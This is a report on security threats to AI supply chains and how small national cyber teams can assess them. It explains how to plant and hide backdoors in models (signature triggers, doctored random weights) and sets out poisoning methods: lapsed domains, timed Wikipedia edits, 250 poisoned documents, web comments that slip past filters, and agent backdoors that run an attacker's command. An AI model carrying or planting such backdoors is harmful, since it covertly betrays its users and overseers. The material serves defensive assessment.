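# Security threats to AI supply chains, and how national cyber teams with few resources can assess them

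## What an AI system is built from and who checks it

An AI supply chain is everything that goes into an AI system: its data, its model, the software and machines that run it, and the outside services it relies on. Few organisations make all of these themselves. A hospital or ministry that wants an AI assistant will usually adapt a model that a company has already trained and run it with free software on rented computers. Anyone who can tamper with one of those parts may be able to change the assistant's answers, read what its users type, or shut it down.

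In October 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued guidance on AI supply chains with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It lists six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. A single item, such as one dataset or one software library, is also called a component. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) has a separate heading for the run-time environment but none for third-party services. The six-part list is more useful to a government that rents much of what it uses, because it includes those services.

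In a hypothetical but ordinary case, the health ministry of a small state wants an assistant that answers questions from clinic staff. Its engineers download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves. The engineers fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller dataset) using public medical text and local clinical notes. They run the result on a rented cloud server with open-source libraries. When a question is too hard for this model, the system sends it to a larger model abroad through an API router, a service that passes requests to models on other companies' computers.

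### From training data to a running service

The assistant's oldest component is text that other people wrote, which developers use to train a language model in a first stage called pretraining. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, to make the best use of its computing budget. No developer can read that much text, and much of it comes from websites the developer doesn't control. Some datasets are only lists of links. The NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency, and its partners warn that a link may lead to a domain whose registration has lapsed. Whoever buys the domain then controls what that link delivers to anyone who later downloads the dataset. Outsiders can also edit Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots at known times, so an attacker could time an edit to appear in one.

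After pretraining, developers train the model further on examples that people write and rank by hand. In the pipeline NIST describes, writers first supply ideal answers for the model to imitate. Other people then compare answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. The developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. There is far less of this data than web text, and its quality is higher, but the annotators and whoever writes their instructions can still affect the resulting model.

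The developer can now sell access to the model or give away the weights. Developers that give away the weights usually withhold the training data and code, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats "open-weight" as a more accurate name than "open source" for most public models. The ministry therefore has all of its model's weights but no full record of the data and code that produced them.

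A fine-tuned version of an existing model is a derived model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses that term for a model made by further training, quantising or merging existing weights, but not for one that shares only another model's design or code. Quantising means storing the weights less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper machines. Some developers instead publish adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that users load on top of a model to change its behaviour.

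Models adapted from other models can form long lines of descent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing them. One family, which starts with IBM's Granite 3.1, had 147 members over five generations. IBM's model had eighteen direct descendants, thirteen of them quantised copies, and only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own. A ministry that picked a model from the last generation would depend on IBM and on every later publisher in that model's line.

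A merged model has several parents. In one common method, which Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, set out, the publisher starts from a base model B and several fine-tuned versions of it, W₁, W₂ and so on, and computes each table of weights in the new model as

W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B) + …

Each bracket is the change made by one round of fine-tuning, and each λ sets how much of that change goes into the merge. The publisher can merge the models without any training or any of the parents' data. If somebody hid a harmful change in W₁, the merge includes it too, scaled by λ₁. The merged model has to be tested to find out whether that change still works.

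Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a field where publishers can name one or more parent models, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the entry. Bin Adil and Aamir cite Horwitz and colleagues' finding that more than 60% of models on the site had no documented parent. A model's origin can also be disputed. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that a statistical pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE correlated at 0.927 with the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis. Bin Adil and Aamir wrote their tool with such disputes in mind. It samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that would take about 15 gigabytes to download in full, and it identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models in their test.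 The test was small and used models with well-documented origins, and the method cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs.

The best available figures on who supplies base models also come from the parent field. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and the fine-tunes and other adaptations that name them as parents. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 1% of new adaptations in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026, when Chinese models together had 70%. The February figure may be unusually high because Alibaba released a new Qwen version that month, but Qwen's share had been at least 40% since May 2025. Traffic on OpenRouter, an API router, has also moved towards Chinese models, though DeepSeek leads there. Even at 40%, a flaw in Qwen's base models could reach a large share of the systems that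 others build on open models, including systems in ministries that have never dealt with Alibaba.

Before anyone can use a model, its publisher has to package it. The publisher saves the weights as a serialised model file in one of several formats, some of which can run code when a user loads the file. The package also includes a tokeniser, which splits text into fragments, and often a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the model's input text. The publisher then uploads the package to a model hub. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* reports that the site holds over 3 million models and 1 million datasets. Members of an organisation there can contribute to its repositories, within the roles that its administrators set, so many people may have permission to change the files on a well-known company's page. Anyone who steals one of their access tokens may gain the same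 permission.

The model is one of many components on the ministry's server. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) assembles a reference set of 48 open-source projects that cover the work from data collection to serving a model. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies (software they need in order to run). Adding the dependencies of those dependencies gives 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. The ministry would install only some of these packages, but each one has maintainers who can change it. The cloud company controls the underlying machines, storage and network. The machines contain specialised processors, usually graphics chips (GPUs), with drivers and firmware from their makers.

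Hard questions are sent outside the country. The API router forwards the text to a model API, the interface through which customers use a model that runs on the provider's computers. The router's operator can usually read and alter traffic in both directions. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the provider can also change the model behind the API without asking its customers.

### The ministry's component list

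| Component | What the ministry's system contains | Who supplies it | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Pretraining text; example answers and rankings; public medical text; local clinical notes | Website authors, dataset publishers, the developer's annotators, clinics | Owners of linked websites; dataset publishers; staff who clean and label the notes |
| Models | Open-weight base model with tokeniser and chat template; the ministry's fine-tuned version | A foreign developer; the ministry's engineers | Anyone with write access to the hub repository; administrators of the ministry's server |
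| Software | Libraries for training and serving; their dependencies; the ministry's own code | Open-source maintainers; the ministry or its contractor | Maintainers of each package; operators of the package registries |
| Infrastructure | Rented server, storage, network, user accounts and logs | Cloud company | The company's administrators; holders of the ministry's account |
| Hardware | GPUs and other processors, with drivers and firmware | Chip and server makers, through the cloud company | The makers; the cloud company |
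| Third-party services | Model hub; API router; foreign model behind its API | Three separate companies, possibly in three countries | Each company, for its own part |

The headings overlap a little, since a rented server is both infrastructure and a third-party service. A list like this of the models, datasets and software in a system is called an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). The last row is the least complete because the foreign model has its own training data, software and hardware, which the ministry has no way to list.

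### Why a model is harder to inspect than a program

Cesarano and Monperrus divide the contents of an AI system into symbolic and trained artifacts. Libraries, training scripts and prompt templates are symbolic because someone wrote down their logic, so a competent reader can work out what they do. Weights are trained artifacts. Their behaviour comes from data and a partly random training process, and nobody can infer it by looking at the numbers. A single model package contains both kinds, such as a chat template that an engineer can read, stored alongside the weights.

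This weakens checks that work well on ordinary software. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If the ministry's hash matches the developer's, the ministry has the file that the developer published, but the match doesn't show how the developer made it. With ordinary software, users can sometimes also rebuild the program from its source code and check whether they get the same file. The eight agencies suggest something similar for models. Cesarano and Monperrus answer, in effect, that training does not give identical weights twice, and their objection looks decisive for a large model. A small ministry could not afford to repeat the training anyway, and it would rarely have the data.

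Models also depend on one another in ways that no package manager records. An adapter is made for one base model, and a prompt may work well with only one version of a model. If a supplier changes either part, the system will often keep running but give worse answers, where a conventional program might have stopped with an error.

Developers run into these difficulties in practice. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) classified 753 posts about security from Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. They found that problems in models and data had few fixes, and that these were often indirect.

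### What a threat model contains

A defender needs a threat model to decide which components to examine first, because a component list gives no basis for ranking them. A threat model states which asset needs protection, who might attack it, what access the attacker has, what the attacker wants, and what protection already exists.

For the ministry, one such statement might read as follows. The asset is the assistant's advice on drug doses. The attacker is a criminal group that has stolen a hub access token from the developer of the base model. The group can replace files on the hub but has no access to the ministry's network. Its goal is to demand money after making the assistant give dangerous advice. The existing protection is a hash that the ministry recorded for the version it tested. The hash will reveal if the files are swapped later, but it is useless if the first download was already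 bad. A change in any of the five entries could call for a different check.

NIST groups attackers' access to a generative model into four capabilities. An attacker who controls training data can carry out data poisoning, which means adding harmful examples to change what the model learns. An attacker who controls the model can alter its weights directly. Either method can produce a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. An attacker may instead control resources that the model reads while it works, such as web pages, or may only be able to send it questions. NIST also distinguishes attackers by knowledge, from a white-box attacker with full knowledge of the system to a black-box attacker with little or none. The ministry should assume that attackers have studied its base model closely, because they can download it too.

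The NIST taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, but not ordinary break-ins, which older taxonomies cover. Smith and Ingram, of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, argue that an intruder who already has access to a system can often manipulate its AI more easily by conventional means than by the mathematical attacks common in the academic literature. A ministry has to plan for both kinds of attack, since either a stolen password or a poisoned dataset could lead to the same wrong dose.

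Computer security has long sorted harm under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails when someone learns what they should not, for instance if the fine-tuned model repeats a patient's notes or the router's operator reads the questions. Integrity fails when the system works against its intended purpose, as when it recommends the wrong drug. Availability fails when clinic staff cannot get timely and reliable access, so an attacker can damage it by slowing the system down as well as by stopping it. NIST calls confidentiality "privacy", and for generative AI it adds a fourth attacker goal, misuse, which means getting around restrictions the system's owner has placed on its outputs. NIST's definitions mostly concern deliberate interference, but Nguyen and colleagues also count accidents. That seems right for a public service, because a clinic that loses its assistant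 for a day has the same problem whether the router's operator suffered an attack or made a mistake.

### Who does the checking

A national cyber team is the government body that advises on, assesses and responds to cyber threats for a country. It includes the national computer security incident response team, or national CSIRT. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025) drew on interviews and surveys with national CSIRTs from twelve countries and found no universally agreed definition of a national CSIRT. *Getting started with a national CSIRT* (2021), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, counts a team as national if it is formally mandated to carry out a national responsibility, even if an independent third party runs it. In August 2025, 96% of European states had a national CSIRT, compared with 87% in Asia, 71% in the Americas, 59% in Africa and 43% in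 Oceania (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025).

Ireland is an example of how a small state does this work. NCSC Ireland's *CSIRT-IE* describes a team that serves a strictly defined constituency, mainly government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and acts as the contact point for foreign partners. The team issues advisories and alerts, and NCSC Ireland's *Services* also lists help during incidents and the detection of infected systems. DCAF's *Introduction to Computer Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs)* (2023), a guidebook for new staff, goes further and includes vulnerability assessment and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission.

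A ministry's own IT staff have control of the system, which the national team usually lacks. The *Global CSIRT Maturity Framework* (2020) contrasts internal teams, which work hands-on in their organisation's network, with teams that serve a whole sector or nation and usually have a limited mandate to enter their constituents' systems. For example, the health ministry's engineers can delete a suspect model file immediately, whereas the national team will generally have to ask them to do it. Some countries also have a CSIRT for the health sector, which may act as an intermediary between the two.

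Regulators can compel organisations to act. A data protection authority, for example, can decide whether clinical notes may lawfully go to a foreign API and order the ministry to stop sending them. A national CSIRT may have some legal powers, but it relies heavily on people reporting problems promptly, and Dominioni and Hinkel report that fear of damage to an organisation's reputation is one reason they stay silent. A team that also punishes the organisations that report to it risks receiving fewer reports.

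An AI evaluation institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, tests what models can do and how well their safeguards hold. Its findings on a base model could be valuable to the ministry, but they would not cover the ministry's fine-tuning, its cloud accounts or the router. Many countries have no such institute. A limited-capacity state is one whose national cyber team lacks the staff, equipment or money to assess the AI components that public services depend on. In such a state, that team may still be responsible for assessing every component on the list.

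## What theory says about proving a model free of backdoors

The health ministry wants someone to certify that its base model has no backdoor. The certificate would have to cover every possible input, because a backdoor may change the model's answers to only a few of them. The ministry can check where the file came from, test the model with questions, or ask an expert to study the weights. Each check can provide some information, but cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that none of them can give this guarantee for every model.

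### Hashes and signatures

A hash check is only as trustworthy as the place where the ministry found the expected hash. An intruder with write access to the developer's hub page could replace both the model and the hash listed beside it, and the check would still pass.

A digital signature makes that swap harder. The publisher generates a secret signing key, sk, and a public verification key, vk. To sign a message m, the publisher computes the signature σ = Sign(sk, m). Anyone who has vk can run Verify(vk, m, σ), which accepts or rejects the signature. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a signature scheme as secure if nobody without sk can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on other messages of their choice. For a model release, the message can be the hash of the file.

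A valid signature shows that someone with the publisher's key signed exactly this file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the file was safe when it was signed. The signature would still be valid if a dishonest employee or a poisoned dataset had already given the model a backdoor, or if a thief had used the key.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, concluded in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that no amount of reading source code protects a user from a program whose makers they cannot trust. His example was a compiler, which translates source code that people can read into a program that a machine can run. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden alterations. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password. When it compiled a new version of itself, it copied both alterations into the new version.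 Thompson could then delete every trace of them from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read that code would find nothing wrong, but the compiler they built from it would still add the password. The ministry is in a worse position than Thompson's reader, because weights have no readable source code.

### What clean tests can establish

Suppose the ministry's engineers draw n questions at random from those that clinics send, and the model answers all of them acceptably. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

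p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the harm being studied, and caution against calling a treatment harmless on so little data. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n. After 100 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 10,000 it could be about 0.03%. If the clinics send 2,000 questions a day, even the lower rate would produce a bad answer roughly every other day.

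That bound holds only for questions that resemble the test questions, and an attacker can send different ones. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, distinguishes the probability ε that a test input contains the trigger from the probability that an input contains it in deployment. A tester who draws inputs at random needs 1/ε tests on average to hit the trigger, and ln(1/η)/ε tests to hit it with probability 1 − η.

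A trigger might be one particular sequence of 12 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, which allows (10⁵)¹² = 10⁶⁰ possible sequences. A tester would need about 3 × 10⁶⁰ random tries for a 95% chance of finding the trigger, which would take about 10⁴⁴ years at a billion tries a second. The attacker knows the sequence and can use it every time. Choosing each test based on earlier answers does not always help. Srivastava proves that if a fraction ε of possible inputs are triggers, scattered at random, m tests have at most an mε chance of hitting one, however the tester picks them.

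Many triggers would be much easier to find. If the trigger is a single token that works on its own, 100,000 tests will cover every possibility, although the tester still has to recognise the bad answer. A trigger such as the name of a common drug will probably turn up in ordinary clinical questions. Testing is therefore still worthwhile, although the 10⁶⁰ figure is a reason not to treat clean results as proof that a model has no backdoor.

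### A signature as a trigger

Anyone who sees a fixed password in use can copy it. Goldwasser and colleagues show how an attacker can avoid this weakness with a digital signature. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

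Call the honest classifier h and the backdoored one b. The company treats most of each application as a message m and the small details as a possible signature z. It then builds signature verification into the classifier:

- if Verify(vk, m, z) rejects, b gives the same answer as h;
- if Verify(vk, m, z) accepts, b gives the answer that the company wants.

To trigger the backdoor, the company computes σ = Sign(sk, m) and puts it in place of z. Any input on which b and h differ contains a valid signature, so an inspector who found such an input without the signing key would have forged a signature. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding the backdoor through queries, however the inspector chooses them. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography already depends on them. "Infeasible" here means "would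 take too much computing time", since an inspector with unlimited time could try every input.

Each signature is valid for only one message, so an investigator who recovers several loan applications that trigger the backdoor still cannot produce another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor either. The same paper proves that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that its answers stay the same but gradient descent, the usual training method, no longer changes it. Engineers would presumably notice a model that fine-tuning could not alter, but the result still shows that further training is not guaranteed to clean a model.

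### An inspector who can read the weights

With an open-weight model, the inspector can examine the weights as well as query the model. The signature construction does not hide the verification step, so someone who studies the network might notice it, though they still could not produce a trigger. It is much harder to prove that a backdoor can't be detected from the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues have proved this for two types of network, each with a single hidden layer.

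One is a network trained with random Fourier features. For an input x, its hidden layer computes values of the form

cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training adjusts only the weights that combine the resulting cosines into a yes or a no. The attacker follows this procedure on exactly the data that the client specified, but replaces the random draws with numbers that contain a hidden pattern based on a secret vector. Adding that vector to an input reverses the sign of every cosine and so reverses the answer.

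An inspector would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors to tell the doctored numbers from unaltered ones. This problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the hardness of such problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The other network uses ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Its proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that nobody can efficiently find a faint pattern involving only a few variables in noisy data.

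The attacker needs to control only the random numbers. Even if a client gets proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data, the model could still have a backdoor unless the proof also covers the source of randomness.

This backdoor is weaker than the signature-based one in one respect. Its secret vector is the same for every input, so anyone who sees a triggered input beside the original can subtract one from the other and reuse the difference. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the cosine network, someone without the secret can efficiently find inputs that mislead the model even more effectively than the backdoor does. The trainer therefore gains little from the backdoor, even though an inspector cannot detect it.

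### What this means for language models

Neither theorem shows that any current language model contains a backdoor, or that an inspector who has the model's weights would fail to find one. The query theorem assumes that the attacker can add a verification circuit to a classifier, and it does not establish whether anyone could disguise that circuit in a language model's weights. The theorem about weights requires a hidden layer that stays random, whereas developers ordinarily train every layer of a language model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* calls its result for weights a proof of concept.

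Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. Bogdanov and colleagues extend the result to deep networks and to inspectors with unlimited computing power, but the first layer must still be random and frozen, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. Unlike the earlier one, their backdoor lets the trainer find pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical.

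The closest work to the ministry's case is *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), by Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues. They assume that developers scramble every finished model, backdoored or not, with indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique rewrites programs so that if two programs behave the same way, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. The researchers also extend their backdoor attack to language models by hiding signals in ordinary-looking text. They call their constructions purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) still describes this kind of obfuscation as impractical.

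The main obstacle to proving theorems about backdoors in ordinary trained models is that nobody can describe clean weights mathematically. When weights are random, their distribution is known, so a proof can compare the tampered weights with it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports a backdoor in modern networks that defeated the weight-based defences in its experiments, but without a mathematical description of clean weights it gives no full proof that the backdoor is undetectable. Researchers have therefore neither proved nor ruled out that an ordinary language model could contain an undetectable backdoor.

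### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences don't depend on detection. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers, with results wrapping round at a fixed limit, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, a user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. The u cancels out. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so if the user repeats this with fresh random numbers, the most common result will almost certainly be correct, even though the user never learns which inputs were bad.

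A similar method works on a model whose correct answers lie close to a linear function of its inputs. To check the answer at a suspicious point, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with it and that each look like a typical input. The model is probably right about both, so the defender extends the line through their answers to estimate the correct answer at the suspicious point. The defender repeats this with new pairs and takes the median estimate. An attacker who corrupted only the suspicious point, or the area around it, gains nothing. The method loses precision, because in the basic version small errors grow in proportion to the number of input variables.

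The paper proves comparable results for polynomials and for some simple yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. In every case the defender has to know something about the form of the function that gives the correct answers. If safe drug doses followed a known linear formula, the ministry could use the method, but it would have little need for a language model because it could calculate the doses from the formula. Nobody has such a formula for free-text medical advice.

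*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes combining several models instead. The algorithm either produces an output or abstains, and its risk is competitive with that of the safest models in the group, even though the user doesn't know which those are. The safe models must overlap in the outputs they are likely to give, and each model must supply the probabilities of its outputs, which a model API may not do. A ministry would also need models with separate origins, because five fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model could all have inherited the same backdoor.

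### When detection is feasible

Checking each input as it arrives may be easier for a defender than certifying the model in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this check as a game. The attacker chooses a function, receives a randomly drawn trigger, and must then produce a second function that differs from the original at the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must decide which of the two cases it faces.

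With unlimited computing power, the defender nearly always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d (the VC dimension) measures how many different patterns the permitted functions can fit. The defender learns new copies of the function from its outputs on other inputs, then compares their majority vote on the suspicious input with the function's own output. With realistic computing power, this still works for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently, but it fails for general circuits of moderate size if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The game also favors the defender, because a real attacker will usually choose the trigger. Christiano and colleagues note that an attacker with that freedom could easily make the backdoor undetectable.

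What a defender can learn about a backdoor also depends on how the attacker planted it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can act only through the labels on poisoned training examples. For the backdoor to work, ordinary training must be able to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, both sides succeeded when the secret rule was easy and did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

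This result is encouraging for data poisoning, but it helps mainly after an incident, when investigators have already collected triggered inputs. It concerns working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, as the criminal group with the stolen hub token could.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that no detector can work universally without some assumption about the attacker, except when the data can take very few values. They stress that detection can still work in particular settings. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, conclude from this result that researchers can compare detectors only on a stated class of backdoors. A national team that receives a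 clean result from a detector needs to know which class its developers designed it to find.

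## Experiments on poisoned training data

An attacker can sometimes reach a model's training data just by publishing text on the web. Until 2025, researchers usually measured such attacks by the percentage of the data that the attacker controlled. In the 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which much later work builds on, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining text. If attacks always needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it. For a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly 150,000 long documents. Newer experiments show that some attacks do need a fixed percentage, but others don't.

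### Getting altered data into a dataset

Most early studies assumed that the attacker could change the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) checked whether an outsider could. It studied ten datasets that consist of links to images and found lapsed domains in all of them. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for $60 a year or less.

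To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each one and logged the requests. They served no altered images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of a dataset of about 400 million. The attack made the trained model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

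Carlini and colleagues also examined timed edits to Wikipedia. Wikipedia's snapshot program copies articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when it will copy a given page. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but about 32% of reversions take more than an hour. The researchers estimated that well-timed edits could get into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves. Their estimate leaves out account bans and limits on editing speed, so a real attacker would probably achieve less.

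Some of these weaknesses have since been reduced. Six of the datasets now publish a hash for every image, and the most popular download tool can check them, but three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release still had no hashes. Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. The researchers suggested holding each Wikipedia snapshot for a day so that trusted editors' corrections could be added. They found no sign that anyone had used the lapsed-domain attack on the two datasets they searched.

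### How many documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the percentage assumption directly. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data for each of these eight set-ups and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

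Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and to behave normally otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as though the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Sensible prose has a low perplexity and random tokens have a very high one.

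The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-weight model and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the smallest model. The attack worked about equally well on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times larger for the smallest.

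Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, on data that included passages that switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned passages switched language about equally often, regardless of the share.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to what the health ministry would do. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found a similar result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's API. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made it switch language more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or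 100,000. The number needed depends on the training settings. With 1,000 examples, adjusting the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, moved the threshold from 20 poisoned examples to 90.

The percentage of training data that is poisoned still matters when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining text and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. They found that Δ ≈ C × εᵃ, where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. More clean text would therefore reduce this kind of damage, though it did little to stop Souly and colleagues' backdoors.

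Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, in models of up to 13 billion weights, which is far below the size of frontier models. They also put their documents directly into the training data, bypassing the filters a developer might have used to remove them.

### What filters remove

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would get past those filters. They considered an attacker who posts comments under web pages, and simulated this on saved copies of pages without posting anything on real sites. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Filters for length, repetition, language and quality then let through 5.5% of what remained. The chance that an attempt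 on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need fewer attempts. But the estimate leaves out spam protection, and fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account.

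The figure of 250 may not apply to this kind of attack. Graf and colleagues planted fluent questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, whereas Souly and colleagues' documents contained hundreds of random tokens. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues did this, random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents. A harmful answer survived in 70%, but its trigger survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65%. Rewriting therefore seems useful against strange strings but much less so against fluent falsehoods.

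Developers could also strip out comments or give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, as Graf and colleagues suggest. The ministry can't do this for a base model someone else has trained, but it can inspect its own fine-tuning data. If 90 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a person who reads 330 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If 90 of 100,000 are poisoned, the person would have to read about 3,300 for the same chance. The reader also has to recognise a poisoned example, which would be easy with gibberish and hard with a plausible but wrong drug dose.

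### What later training removes

Training after pretraining can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the language switch faded slowly, but it faded much faster when they trained the model to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia. The test favoured the defence because the researchers knew which behaviour to correct.

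Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran a harder experiment. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then gave each model a full course of training on clean data to turn it into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker had chosen.

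The backdoor survived, and it was stronger in larger models. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest agent produced the command on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. These figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. With a rare trigger that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, the figure for the largest agent was 10.5%. The agents almost never produced the command without a trigger, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

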